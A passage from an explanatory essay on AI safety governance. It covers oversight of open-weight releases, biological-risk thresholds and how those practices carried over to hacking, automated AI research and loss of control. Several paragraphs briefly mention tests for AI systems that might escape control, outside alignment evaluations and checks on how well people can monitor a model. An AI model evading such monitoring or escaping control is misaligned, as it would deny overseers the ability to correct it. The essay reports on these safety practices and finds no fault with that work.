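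Developers of open models mostly judge their own releases. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, objects that these judgements rest on companies' internal frameworks and a changing standard, with no outside oversight. Beam's developer did use some outside evaluations, and it compared the model's biological abilities with those of 12 open models. Such a comparison shows what one release adds, but not how much ability has built up over many releases. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would measure that cumulative increase.

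Limits on open weights could also harm AI safety research. The Centre for Future Generations notes that open models let independent researchers study and stress-test AI systems directly, which they can rarely do with closed ones. A rule meant to prevent a biological attack could therefore slow research on loss of control, unless developers of closed models gave outside researchers much better access.

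Export controls are only a partial answer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work, but only if applied at the right points.

The evidence that chatbots help novices in a laboratory is still contested, so a company invites suspicion when it uses biology to argue for restrictions on its competitors. That suspicion could spread from the dispute about open weights to the motives behind AI safety legislation in general, as it does in Stokel-Walker's headline. One article does not show that the public or Congress has lost trust.

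### Whether the practices carried over to other risks

Defenders of the focus on biology can argue that it produced methods that later helped with other dangers. Not all of these methods came from work on biology, since the Alignment Research Center was already developing tests before 2023 for systems that might escape control. But biological risk was the first risk that led Anthropic and OpenAI to activate stronger safeguards under their release rules.

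Capability thresholds have carried over from biology best to hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result, much as it had for biology a year earlier.

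The method has worked less well for automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its February 2026 judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too capable for most of the tests. By September the company was checking whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and said its measures did not show one. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. He disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

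Outside testing has carried over from biology to loss of control better than thresholds have. UK AISI and Apollo Research both evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment, and UK AISI also examined how well people could monitor the model. Mythos 5.2's alignment chapter includes a section on UK AISI's testing, so the refusals reported in September apparently did not end the institute's work with Anthropic. But Anthropic still describes the overall risk in words such as "low", and no test result would automatically require stronger safeguards.

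Outside checks are now spreading beyond individual risks. In December the companies behind the White House accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules on biology, but on misalignment the auditor will have to judge whether the company's argument is convincing, which requires expertise few people outside the companies have.
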